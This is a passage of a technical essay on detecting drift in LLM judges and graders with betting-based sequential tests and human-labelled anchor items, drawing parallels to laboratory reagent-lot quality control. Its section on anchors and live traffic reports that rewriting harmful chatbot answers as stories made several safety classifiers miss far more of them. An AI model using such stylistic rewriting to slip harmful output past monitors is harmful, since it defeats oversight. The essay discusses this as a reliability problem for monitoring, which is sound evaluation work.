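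The gambler must choose λ before seeing the next score. Li sets it to the average distance of earlier scores from the baseline, divided by their average squared distance. This is close to a rule in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), under which the gambler bets more when past results lie far from the baseline and vary little. A cap on λ prevents any single result from pushing the gambler's wealth below zero.

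Li runs one bet in each direction for each scoring criterion and raises an alarm when any bet reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the tolerated risk of a false alarm. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100.

This threshold works because of Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with one unit, bet against an unchanged judge, and stop if they reach 100. The bets are fair, so the group still has 1,000 units on average, and nobody can have less than zero. On average, then, at most ten gamblers can reach 100. Each bet therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if the judge is unchanged, no matter how long the betting continues or how often anybody checks. With ten bets running, the chance that at least one reaches 100 is at most 10%.

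The real risk of a false alarm is usually lower. In Li's experiment, the anchors gave false alarms in two of the 60 streams where nothing changed, or about 3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why such tests are conservative over a limited period, and notes that this isn't necessarily a defect. A team that commits to an end date can use a lower threshold and detect changes sooner, but it may lose the guarantee if it continues past that date.

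### The guard window

When the judge becomes harsher, both parts of the monitor are affected, and the main monitor may raise its alarm first. Li therefore makes the team wait for a set number of live items, the guard window, before blaming the product. The verdicts are:

- **none**, if neither part raises an alarm
- **judge**, if the anchors raise an alarm, unless it comes after the guard window has closed
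- **system**, if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors have not done so by the end of the guard window

Suppose the main monitor raises an alarm at item 600 and the anchors trigger one at item 800. The verdict is "system" with a guard window of 50 items, but "judge" with a window of 300. A longer window delays the diagnosis of real product faults, but it doesn't increase the risk of a false anchor alarm, because that risk is limited no matter how long the monitoring runs.

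If the product and the judge both change, the intended verdict is still "judge". Li reasons that nobody should trust the main monitor's alarm if the judge behind it has changed. This is sensible as a first response, but the team still has to check the product afterwards. It could repair the judge and re-score stored outputs, or test the product's model directly. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of betting for such a direct test.

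### A rough calculation of how many anchor scores are needed

With a well-chosen bet, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by about δ²/2σ² per anchor score. Here δ is the shift in the judge's average score, and σ is the SD of the gap between judge and human from one anchor to the next. The number of anchor scores needed to reach the threshold is therefore roughly

n ≈ ln(2R/α) · 2σ²/δ²

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form of bet to check whether deployed models treat two groups of people equally. Its upper bound on the expected time to detect a difference also grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference.

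These figures assume a σ of 0.25, one step on a five-level scale. With five criteria and α = 0.1, a shift of 0.15 takes about 26 anchor scores to detect. A shift of 0.07 takes about 117, because halving the shift roughly quadruples the number needed. The estimates assume a gambler who knows the best bet from the start, so a real monitor will often need more.

### A more lenient judge

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers rated on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the TL;DR dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Li used 1,498 items from each. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The strong judge was Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview.

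In one condition, Li replaced this judge with another Google model, gemini-3.5-flash, from item 300 onwards. Li calls this a "silent version bump", although it was a deliberate swap between two differently named models. The new judge was slightly more lenient. On HelpSteer2, average scores rose by 0.022 to 0.072 on four criteria and barely changed on correctness. On TL;DR, they rose by 0.031 to 0.071.

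The anchors strongly affected whether the monitor detected the change. The second column of the table is simple arithmetic based on the 900 items that followed the change.

| Anchor set and frequency | Anchor scores after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors, every 20th item | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 anchors, every 8th item | 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
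| 200 anchors, every 5th item | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The rough formula gives about 110 scores for the largest of these shifts, which fits the results well. The monitor almost never detected the shift with 45 scores, detected it about half the time with 112, and usually detected it with 180. In the successful configuration, the median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The 60 detections on HelpSteer2 may include two false alarms, because a separate comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%.

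None of these runs ended in a wrong "system" verdict, but the anchors were only part of the reason. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. The greater danger is that a lenient judge hides a decline in the product. When Li combined the new judge with a worse product, the monitor with 200 anchors still reported a judge change in 98% of HelpSteer2 runs and 83% of TL;DR runs. In those runs, the team would at least know to stop trusting its scores.

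A team could probably detect such changes with fewer anchor scores by comparing each anchor's new score with the original judge's score for the same text. Li instead compares each gap with an average over the whole set, which adds scatter because judges and humans disagree more about some texts than others. The direct comparison would remove most of that scatter. On helpfulness, for instance, the two judges gave identical scores to 64% of the HelpSteer2 answers. If the other scores differed by one step, the SD of the differences would be about 0.14 instead of the assumed 0.25, and the test would need about 70% fewer scores. The team could still use the human labels to find out whether the judge had moved towards or away from human opinion.

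### A harsher judge

A harsher judge is the more difficult test because it can make an unchanged product look worse. Li kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.152 on HelpSteer2 and 0.230 on TL;DR. Half of the 120 runs on each dataset also included a real decline in the product. The table shows how many of the 120 ended with the verdict "system".

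| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The results were better on TL;DR because the shift was larger and triggered the anchor alarm sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370. In seven of the ten remaining errors on HelpSteer2, the product had got worse, so the verdict "system" was half right. The monitor wrongly reported a decline in the product in only three of 60 runs.

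The monitor fails badly when it has too few anchors. In another condition, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 without changing the product, and used a guard window of 50 items. With 200 anchors and an anchor scored after every fifth item, the monitor wrongly blamed the product in none of the 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and five of 60 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors and an anchor scored after every 20th item, it did so in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. In those runs, a team would have received a clear but wrong verdict, which is arguably worse than an unexplained alarm.

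Improving the main monitor can have the same effect. Li varied the share of live items that went to the strong judge while keeping the anchors and the guard window fixed. On HelpSteer2, when that share increased from 10% to 30%, the proportion of runs with a wrong "system" verdict after the stricter prompt rose from 7% to 33%. A main monitor with more data raises its alarm sooner, which leaves less time for the anchors to show that the judge is at fault. A team that spends more on monitoring its product should therefore spend more on anchors or wait longer before it acts.

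A verdict of "none" also doesn't guarantee that nothing has changed. When only the product got worse, the recommended configuration identified this in 56 of 60 runs on TL;DR but only 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2, where it missed the decline completely in 17 runs. On HelpSteer2, the monitor almost never detected declines in complexity or verbosity, partly because the cheap judge was poor at scoring those criteria.

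### Comparison with simpler tests

Li tested two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test, an ordinary significance test, which compared the most recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. It gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. These rates are higher than Pocock's figures would suggest for the 240 anchor scores in a stream. This is probably because Pocock's tests use all the data so far, while a rolling window keeps dropping old scores, so each test has a partly fresh chance of a false alarm.

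Li describes this z-test as the industry's default practice but offers no survey to support that. The test is also an easy baseline to beat, because a team that used a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm, like the 3 SD limits on a laboratory's control chart, would have far fewer false alarms.

The Page–Hinkley test came closer to matching the betting test. Like the cusum chart, it adds up deviations until the total passes a limit. Li used 60 extra unchanged streams to set the limit so that about 10% of unchanged streams would give a false alarm. The false alarm rate stayed within that target on both datasets, but the test detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs. It detected the stricter prompt in 65% and 100% of runs, respectively, and the artificial drop of 0.25 every time, though more slowly than the betting test did. A different setting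 for how small a deviation to ignore might have narrowed the gap on the lenient judge. The betting test has the practical advantage of needing no unchanged streams for tuning.

### What it costs

Li expresses costs as a fraction of the cost of sending every live item to the strong judge. The cheap judge costs an eighth as much per call, so running it on everything adds 0.125. Scoring 30% of the live items with the strong judge adds 0.30, and an anchor score after every fifth item adds 0.20. With some variation between runs, the total is about 0.64. The best results for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 needed the longer guard window, which raised the cost to between 0.68 and 0.71. A version that costs 0.21 misses most declines in the product.

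These figures cover only calls to the judges. Li's human labels came with the datasets, while a company would have to pay people to label its 200 anchors.

The anchors should be relatively cheaper for a busy product, because the number of scores needed to detect a given shift doesn't depend on traffic. At Li's price of $0.00156 per strong call, 110 calls cost about 17 cents. A product with a million conversations a day doesn't need to re-score 200,000 anchors daily, as long as it also limits how many live items go to the strong judge. If the main monitor received far more data than the anchors provide, wrong "system" verdicts would become common again.

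### Running the monitor for months

Li's streams had only 60 anchor scores before the change. The test would probably take longer to detect a change that came after a long stable period. The size of the bet depends on the average of past scores. If that average covers the whole history, as the formula suggests, thousands of normal scores will keep the bet small long after the judge has changed.

A rough extension of the earlier formula shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of scores that the first formula gives and a the number of scores before the change. The number needed after the change, M, is then approximately the solution of

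M² = N(a + M)

For the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, N is about 25. With 60 earlier scores, M is about 53, which is closer than N to the 74 implied by Li's median delay. With 10,000 earlier scores, M is more than 500. The anchor monitor would still detect the change eventually, but the main monitor might have signalled a change in the product long before then.

One solution is to calculate the bet from recent scores only, which keeps the guarantee as long as the gambler sets each bet before seeing the next score. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a more systematic method, which starts a new bet at every observation and adds up the wealth of all the bets, so there is always a new bet when a change occurs. In its basic form, this method controls the average time between false alarms. It can also limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, as Li's test does, but the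 detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a grader that runs for years, the average time between false alarms seems more useful to control, because most teams can tolerate one false alarm a year, and limiting the chance of ever having one makes real changes harder to detect.

The baseline is another weak point over long periods. Li scored each output once with each judge and replayed the stored scores in every run, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A real judge's scores for the same text vary. If that variation has an SD of 0.1, a baseline from a single pass over 200 anchors would typically be wrong by about 0.007. In the test, this error would look like a small, permanent change in the judge, and by the first formula it would cause a false alarm after roughly 11,500 anchor scores. At one anchor per five live items,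 that is about 58,000 items, which a popular chatbot could produce in a day. Averaging ten passes to set the baseline would delay the false alarm about tenfold but require 1,800 extra judge calls.

### When the standard or the traffic moves

The anchors show whether the judge has moved relative to a fixed set of human labels, but people can change their minds about what a good answer is. If a company decides that its chatbot should give shorter answers, last year's labels no longer match its standard. A judge with an updated prompt would then trigger the alarm for correctly applying the new standard, while a judge with the old prompt would look stable. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and setting a new baseline. The team has to record why it did so, or it could erase the evidence of real drift.

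Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that even a fixed judge may lose agreement with human opinion because users start bringing different kinds of cases. They call this "judge drift" too, although the judge would still give the same text the same score. Frozen anchors can't reveal the problem, since they contain only the old kinds of cases. Under Li's rules the verdict could be "none", or even "system" if the judge were too harsh on the new cases.

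To detect this, a team needs human labels for recent traffic. PromptOps collects such feedback continuously and rewrites the judge's prompt when its errors grow, but the experiments used ready-made labels for every item, which a real company wouldn't have. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) tries to reduce the number of labels needed to decide whether to accept a new version of a model. It uses an LLM judge to choose which prompts people should label, then uses the labels to correct the judge's estimate. However, the paper cites an earlier result that this kind of correction can at best halve the number of labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

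## The 2017 creatinine error: control samples passed while patients' results were wrong

On November 16, 2017, laboratory staff at the First Affiliated Hospital of Nanjing Medical University noticed that several patients' creatinine results didn't fit their symptoms or earlier results. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high value suggests kidney disease. The day's control samples had passed every rule the laboratory used (1_3s, 2_2s, R_4s and 4_1s). *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the staff's findings and gives the result for every sample they investigated.

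### Two controls and 20 patients

The laboratory had started using a new reagent lot by accident, and the technician had skipped the usual comparison with the old one. The old lot had worked well for more than three months and had scored full marks in a national proficiency test that September, so the staff suspected the new lot. They measured samples from 20 patients with both lots. The new lot's results were 34% higher on average, and for ten of the patients the difference exceeded 12%, the total error that Chinese standards allow for creatinine. The results for the two control samples differed by only 0.3% and 1.0% between lots.

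The table shows some of the results, in micromoles per litre.

| Sample | Old lot | New lot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 2 | 51.7 | 121.1 | +134% |
| Patient 5 | 76.0 | 106.9 | +41% |
| Patient 10 | 132.1 | 237.3 | +80% |
| Patient 11 | 134.3 | 142.0 | +6% |
| Low control | 135.0 | 134.6 | −0.3% |
| Patient 15 | 428.3 | 439.3 | +3% |
| High control | 449.5 | 445.0 | −1.0% |
| Patient 20 | 887.9 | 892.1 | +0.5% |

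The error was worst at low concentrations. The best-fitting line through the 20 patients is

new result = 0.94 × old result + 46

An extra 46 micromoles is a much larger relative error for a healthy person than for a patient with failing kidneys. Over the previous month, the daily patient median had stayed between 61 and 70. The line predicts that a true value of 66 would read about 108 with the new lot, and the median for the 360 patients tested on November 16 was 102. The low control, at 135, was about twice as concentrated as a typical patient's sample, so at least half of the patients had values below the range the controls covered.

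The gap in coverage is only part of the explanation. The low control had a concentration of 135, at which the line predicts a reading of about 172 with the new lot, but its reading didn't rise at all. Chen and colleagues point to the control's matrix (everything in the sample other than the creatinine), which differs from that of patients' blood. A third control at 66 might therefore have missed the fault too. The matrix also seems to have varied between patients, since patients 10 and 11 had almost the same creatinine level, but one result rose by 105 and the other by 8.

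The creatinine test uses two reagents, so the staff tested each new reagent with the old lot of the other to find the faulty one. Patient 2's result was 125.0 with the new Reagent 1 and the old Reagent 2, but 55.2 with the old Reagent 1 and the new Reagent 2, so the new lot of Reagent 1 was the cause. Chen and colleagues could not say what was wrong with it, but they suggest a change in its ingredients or damage in transport or storage.

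The same method works for a grader. If a team has changed both the judge model and the prompt, it can score the anchors with the new model and old prompt, then with the old model and new prompt. This only works if the team still has access to the old model and prompt.

The Nanjing staff caught the error before issuing any of the 360 reports because somebody compared the results with what was known about the patients. They then re-ran all the samples with the old lot. The jump in the daily median would also have revealed the error, and patient-based quality control monitors that kind of signal.

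### Commutability and how to test it

A control material is commutable if it responds to a change in the instrument as real patient samples do, and the Nanjing controls were not commutable. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues stress in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (2018) that commutability is always defined for a pair of measurement procedures. A control that tracks patient samples well between one pair of reagent lots may fail to do so between the next pair. Miller and colleagues also warn that preservatives, freezing and pooling blood from several donors can alter how a sample behaves.

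To test a control, a laboratory measures it and a set of patient samples under two conditions, such as with the old and new lots. It then plots the results from one condition against those from the other, fits a line through the patient results, and checks whether the control falls within their scatter. The usual limits are a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of further patient results.

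*Different Analytical Modes on Automatic Hematology Analyzers for Testing Quality Control Materials* gives an example with two machines that count blood cells. One control had a white-cell count of 15.77 on the first machine. A patient sample with that count should have read between 15.70 and 16.31 on the second machine, but the control read 16.77, so it failed. Two less concentrated versions of the same product passed, so a control can be commutable (behave like a patient sample) at one concentration and not at another.

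Surprisingly, both of the Nanjing controls pass under this method. A rough calculation from the 20 published results puts the limits for the low control at about 112 to 233, and its reading of 134.6 is well inside them. The faulty lot scattered the patients' results so widely that almost any control would have passed. The white-cell control failed for being 5% off the line because the blood counts scattered very little.

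Miller, Schimmel and colleagues make a similar objection to scatter-based limits, that the criterion changes with the precision of the procedures. They recommend setting a fixed limit in advance, based on how large a difference would affect medical decisions. A control passes if the whole margin of error around its difference from patient results lies within the limit, fails if the whole margin lies outside, and is undecided if the margin crosses the limit. Even with a generous limit of 12%, the low control in Nanjing would have failed, because patient results at that concentration rose by about 28% (margin of error 17% to 39%) and the control's result didn't change.

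### How often controls mislead

The Nanjing error was an extreme case of a common problem. In *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots*, Miller, Erek and colleagues (2011) examined records of 661 reagent lot changes, covering 82 substances and 18 control materials. In 40.9% of 1,483 comparisons, the change in the control's result differed significantly from the change in patients' results.

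In 83.1% of the comparisons, the control moved by less than 1 SD, which a laboratory would normally interpret as no change. Yet in 37.7% of these cases the patients' results had changed by a significantly different amount. When the control moved by 1 SD or more, such mismatches were more common, at 57.0%. A laboratory that recalibrated its analyser to bring such a control back to its target could therefore introduce an error into results that had been correct. Some of the significant differences were probably too small to affect a patient, so the rate of harmful mismatches is probably lower than the overall 40.9%. Even so, the controls alone do not seem to be enough to justify approving a new lot.

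The Mayo Clinic had trouble with its test for IGF-1, a hormone that doctors measure to detect an excess of growth hormone. *Evaluation of variables influencing the measurement of insulin-like growth factor-1* (Bancos, Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 2,747 patients with repeated measurements between 2007 and 2010. For 117 of them (4%), the result was above the normal range but the rest of the medical record indicated a false positive. Doctors repeated the measurement in 52 of these patients, and 34 later had a normal result. Because of the false positives, 21 of the 117 also had a glucose tolerance test, in which the patient drinks a sugar solution and staff check whether growth hormone falls.

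At the time, Bancos and colleagues blamed natural variation and problems with the test. In Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Ravinder Singh and Alicia Algeciras-Schimnich comment on hormone measurement in CAP Today* (2018), Algeciras-Schimnich, who led the division responsible, says the laboratory eventually traced the problem to inconsistent reagent lots. It later switched to a different method of its own.

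In both hospitals, the first clue was that a result didn't fit the patient. Teams that run graders get fewer such clues. Users may complain about a bad answer, but if a judge gives a mediocre answer 80 instead of 70, probably nobody outside the team will notice.

### When anchor items don't follow live traffic

An anchor item has a big advantage over a control sample because text doesn't need preservatives, so the anchor can be an exact copy of something the grader scored in normal use. But the anchor set as a whole can still differ from live traffic. Its items may come from an older model or cover different topics, and the set will have few borderline cases if the team keeps only items on which its human raters agreed.

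These differences matter if a change in the grader affects some kinds of text more than others. The closest parallel to Nanjing is *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026). Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench safety benchmark, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled all the answers under 12 prompts that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge labelled harmful under two of the prompts.

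| Model that wrote the answers | Prompt A | Prompt B | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | +24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.8 | +17.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3 | 23.0 | +14.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.5 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

A team with only MiniMax answers in its anchor set would have seen no change, while the share of DeepSeek's answers labelled harmful nearly tripled. The effect also depended on topic. Across the 12 prompts, the share labelled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests and by zero for harassment requests, where the judge never labelled an answer harmful. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was more accurate.

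As in Nanjing, the level of the samples is probably part of the explanation. If a model refuses nearly everything, few of its answers are close to the line between harmful and acceptable, so a stricter prompt changes few grades. This is another reason to include borderline items among the anchors.

The style of the text is a separate problem, more like the matrix of a blood sample. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, in other styles without changing the content. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers the same labels at least 99% of the time. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, HarmBench's own classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The miss rate also rose for two other safety classifiers, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard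 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four. Only 50 of the answers were harmful, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers, but HarmBench's is too large to dismiss.

None of these classifiers drifted. But if a chatbot started answering in a more narrative style, a classifier could miss three times as many harmful answers while its anchor chart stayed flat.

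Other features of the text have similar effects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on the outputs of models under attack, and found that a judge's accuracy depended on which model had written the text and on the type of harm. It also cites *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Developers often change how much their chatbots apologise, so traffic could realistically move away from an anchor set in this way.

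### Reference answers that stop being informative

Some benchmarks, such as Arena-Hard, compare every model with one fixed opponent. Researchers also call this opponent an "anchor", although it is a model and not a stored item with a human label. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges. They compared the resulting rankings with those from human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The choice of opponent changed the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while the choice of judge changed it by about 0.18.

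The strongest and weakest models were the worst opponents. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. Models from the middle of the range worked best. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the opponent will have to be replaced over time, because a model in the middle of today's range will be at the bottom once models improve.

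The same should apply to stored anchor items, although the study didn't test them. A set of answers that spanned the quality range two years ago may now consist mostly of answers any current judge would mark down. The judge would score them consistently, so a change in how it scores good answers would go unnoticed.

### Judges that miss the edits that matter

A flat anchor chart can also mean that the judge's scores don't depend on the right thing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges assess whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims were harmless, such as a new format or a different order of clauses. Others made the claim too strong, such as changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a statement about all basins. Three human annotators checked every edit, and the study kept only the edits that most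 of them agreed had the intended effect.

The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1% of the edits that changed the right answer, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9.3%. Edits that removed a hedge such as "may" were the hardest to catch, with 21.0% caught.

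These are small edits to single sentences, and judges would surely do better on cruder mistakes. Still, the result suggests adding pairs to an anchor set, each made up of a correct answer and a copy with a small edit that makes it wrong. The team can then chart how often the judge scores the correct answer higher. If a new version of the judge relied more on style and less on content, this rate would fall, though the average score might not change.

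### A commutability test for anchor items

A team can test its anchors whenever it has two versions of a grader, such as when it is considering a new judge model. It scores the anchors and a random sample of fresh live traffic with both versions, then compares the average score change in the two groups. The live sample doesn't need human labels, because at this stage the team only wants to know whether the two groups' scores change by similar amounts.

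Suppose the team decides in advance to tolerate a gap of up to 2 points out of 100 between the average score changes on anchors and on live outputs. The new judge lowers the scores of 200 anchors by 0.5 points on average and those of 300 live outputs by 4.0 points, so the gap is 3.5 points. If the SD of the individual changes is 8 for the anchors and 10 for the live outputs, the 95% interval for the gap is 1.9 to 5.1. By Miller, Schimmel and colleagues' criteria, the result is undecided, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2. With 600 live outputs and the same averages, the interval would be 2.1 to 4.9, and the anchors would fail because they underestimate the new judge's effect on live outputs by more than 2 points.

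A fixed limit is better here than one based on the scatter, for the same reason as in Nanjing. Judges' scores for individual texts often rise or fall by large amounts, so a prediction interval would be wide enough for almost any anchor to pass.

Averages can also hide a mismatch. The Nanjing fault would have looked minor in a hospital where most patients had kidney failure. Similarly, if the new judge is harsher on long answers and more lenient on short ones, the two effects may cancel out in both the traffic and the anchors. The team should repeat the comparison separately for each main topic, style and source model, and for low, middle and high scores.

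A silent change is harder to test for because the old grader is gone by the time anybody suspects a problem. The team can prepare for this by storing live outputs with their original scores. It can then re-score a random sample of last month's traffic with the current grader and compare the change in scores with the change on the anchors. The sample has to be random because some of the lowest-scoring outputs scored badly by chance. If the team re-scored only those with the lowest scores, their average would rise even with an unchanged grader.

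Commutability is specific to a pair of procedures, so anchors that pass the test for one change may fail it for the next. A team can learn more about its anchors by making several deliberate changes, such as rewording the prompt or substituting another model, and checking each time whether the anchors' scores shift in the same way as the traffic's. This requires only judge calls, and Zhang's 12 prompts would be a good template.

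### Refreshing the anchors without losing the reference

Anchors that matched live traffic a year ago may not match it now. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, wrote 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, close to the judges' training cutoff. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 0.06. An anchor set from before July 2024 would contain none of these terms, so a team could not use it to detect the errors or to measure the improvement from adding a glossary to the judge's prompt.

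One remedy is to replace the anchors regularly with labelled samples of recent traffic, but replacing the whole set at once resets the baseline, which can hide earlier drift. The team can still measure the judge's bias by comparing its scores with the new human labels. The raters may have changed too, so they should also relabel some of the old anchors without seeing the original labels.

Alternatively, the team can replace the set gradually, scoring the outgoing and incoming items side by side for a while to link the new scale to the old one. Each link adds error. If the standard error of one link is 0.5 points and the team makes a link every quarter, the error after two years is about 0.5 × √8, or 1.4 points. That is acceptable for noticing a sudden change but poor for comparing this year's chatbot with one from two years ago.

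It therefore seems best to keep two groups of anchors. A permanent core allows direct comparison with the past, while a rotating group is updated to match current traffic. If scores shift in both groups, the judge's grading has probably changed overall. If they shift only in the rotating group, on items the judge has scored before, the change affects newer kinds of text, and a team with only the old core would have missed it. Keeping two groups requires more human labelling, and with a fixed budget each group will be smaller and its chart noisier.

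The core doesn't have to resemble live traffic closely. In their French recommendations, Giannoli and colleagues accept non-commutable controls for monitoring a single laboratory's consistency, provided the controls are more sensitive to faults than patient samples are. A core of borderline items could likewise serve as an early warning. But its scores would shift more than those of ordinary traffic, so the team should never use the size of that shift to correct live scores. To make that correction, the team needs the rotating group or a re-scored sample of the traffic itself.

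## Replacing a judge model with its successor: a 2026 study of version changes

When a hospital laboratory is about to run out of a reagent lot, staff measure some patients' samples with both the old lot and the new one. A team that replaces its judge model has much the same problem. It needs to find out, while it can still use both judges, whether a score from the new one means the same as a score from the old one.

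### How a laboratory approves a new reagent lot

*User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure known to laboratories as EP26. Laboratories do most of the work once for each test, before any new lot arrives. The laboratory director chooses the critical difference, which is the largest medically acceptable difference between lots, and then looks up how many patient samples staff must measure to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large.

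In one example, the critical difference is three times the test's SD within a single lot, and the laboratory wants at least a 90% chance of detecting it. The tables specify three patient samples and a rejection limit of 0.6 times the critical difference. Staff measure the three samples with both lots and reject the new lot if the average difference exceeds the limit.

The limit has to be lower than the critical difference, because otherwise a lot that was off by exactly the critical difference would pass half the time. If the SD is 1 unit, the average difference over three samples has an SD of √(2/3), or 0.82 units. With a limit of 1.8 units, a lot that is truly off by 3 units fails 93% of the time, while a lot with no difference fails about 3% of the time.

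Three samples are enough only because this test's imprecision is small compared with the critical difference. If the critical difference is 1.5 SD, the laboratory needs ten samples. It needs 114 if about 10% of the variance comes from differences between runs, because those differences affect all the samples in a run together and don't average out.

Laboratories judge a new reagent lot by its results on patient samples, because control samples may not be commutable, meaning they may not respond to the new lot as patient samples do. Under the flowchart in CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide*, a laboratory accepts the lot and updates the controls' target values if patient results agree but control results have shifted. In *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, Ambade, Misra and colleagues (2021)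 found that control and patient results changed by significantly different amounts in ten of 60 lot changes at their laboratory in Pune, India.

The procedure compares each lot only with the one before, so a series of small, acceptable shifts could add up. Ambade and colleagues looked for a cumulative shift in three tests over five consecutive lot changes and didn't find one. A team that replaces its judge every year runs the same risk.

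### Three ways a judge can change

Laboratories mainly look at the average difference between lots. Zhang and Yang argue that an average isn't enough for judges, because changes that produce the same average can need different repairs. They write a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g converts the total to the scoring scale. A new version of the judge can differ in any of these.

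Suppose a judge scores three research proposals and counts soundness twice as much as novelty. The last three columns of the table show what three different successors might do.

| Proposal | Soundness, novelty | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6, 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5, 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the origin has moved (a change in b), every score falls by one point, so the team can subtract 1 from its old scores to compare them with the new ones.

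The judge in the "changed order" column counts novelty twice as much as soundness. Its average is one point lower than the old judge's, as is that of the judge with the moved origin, so a team that looked only at averages couldn't tell the two apart. Subtracting 1 from the old scores gives 6, 5 and 3, which has the right average but still puts A ahead of B, while the new judge scores B higher. Any rule that turns higher old scores into higher new scores will keep A ahead. A lookup table that turned 7 into 5 and left 6 alone would work for these three proposals, but it would fail for a fourth that deserved 7 on both criteria, because both judges would give it a 7. The old score doesn't contain the information the team needs, so the team has to score the proposals again.

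The judge in the last column gives everything a 6, so g in the formula has become almost flat. Recalibration can't fix this, and the team shouldn't use this judge.

### Three replacements, scored on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three replacements within families of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. They ran fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could change a judge during the study. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness and identified defects. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 unselected for defects), and the other 300 formed the pool.

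The study had six stages. Before seeing any judge output from a stage, the researchers preregistered its prompts, code and analysis plan. Preregistration proved useful for checking an unplanned analysis, which suggested that showing both versions a list of the proposal's defects brought their scores closer together. The scores converged by 0.21 SD more with that list than with a list from another proposal. The researchers then preregistered a repeat of the analysis on the Mistral pair and found no effect.

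Shifts in the table are measured in SDs of the judges' scores. "Separation" is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in SDs. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two versions' rankings of the pool agree, and the last column shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation | Tau | Top 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
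| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
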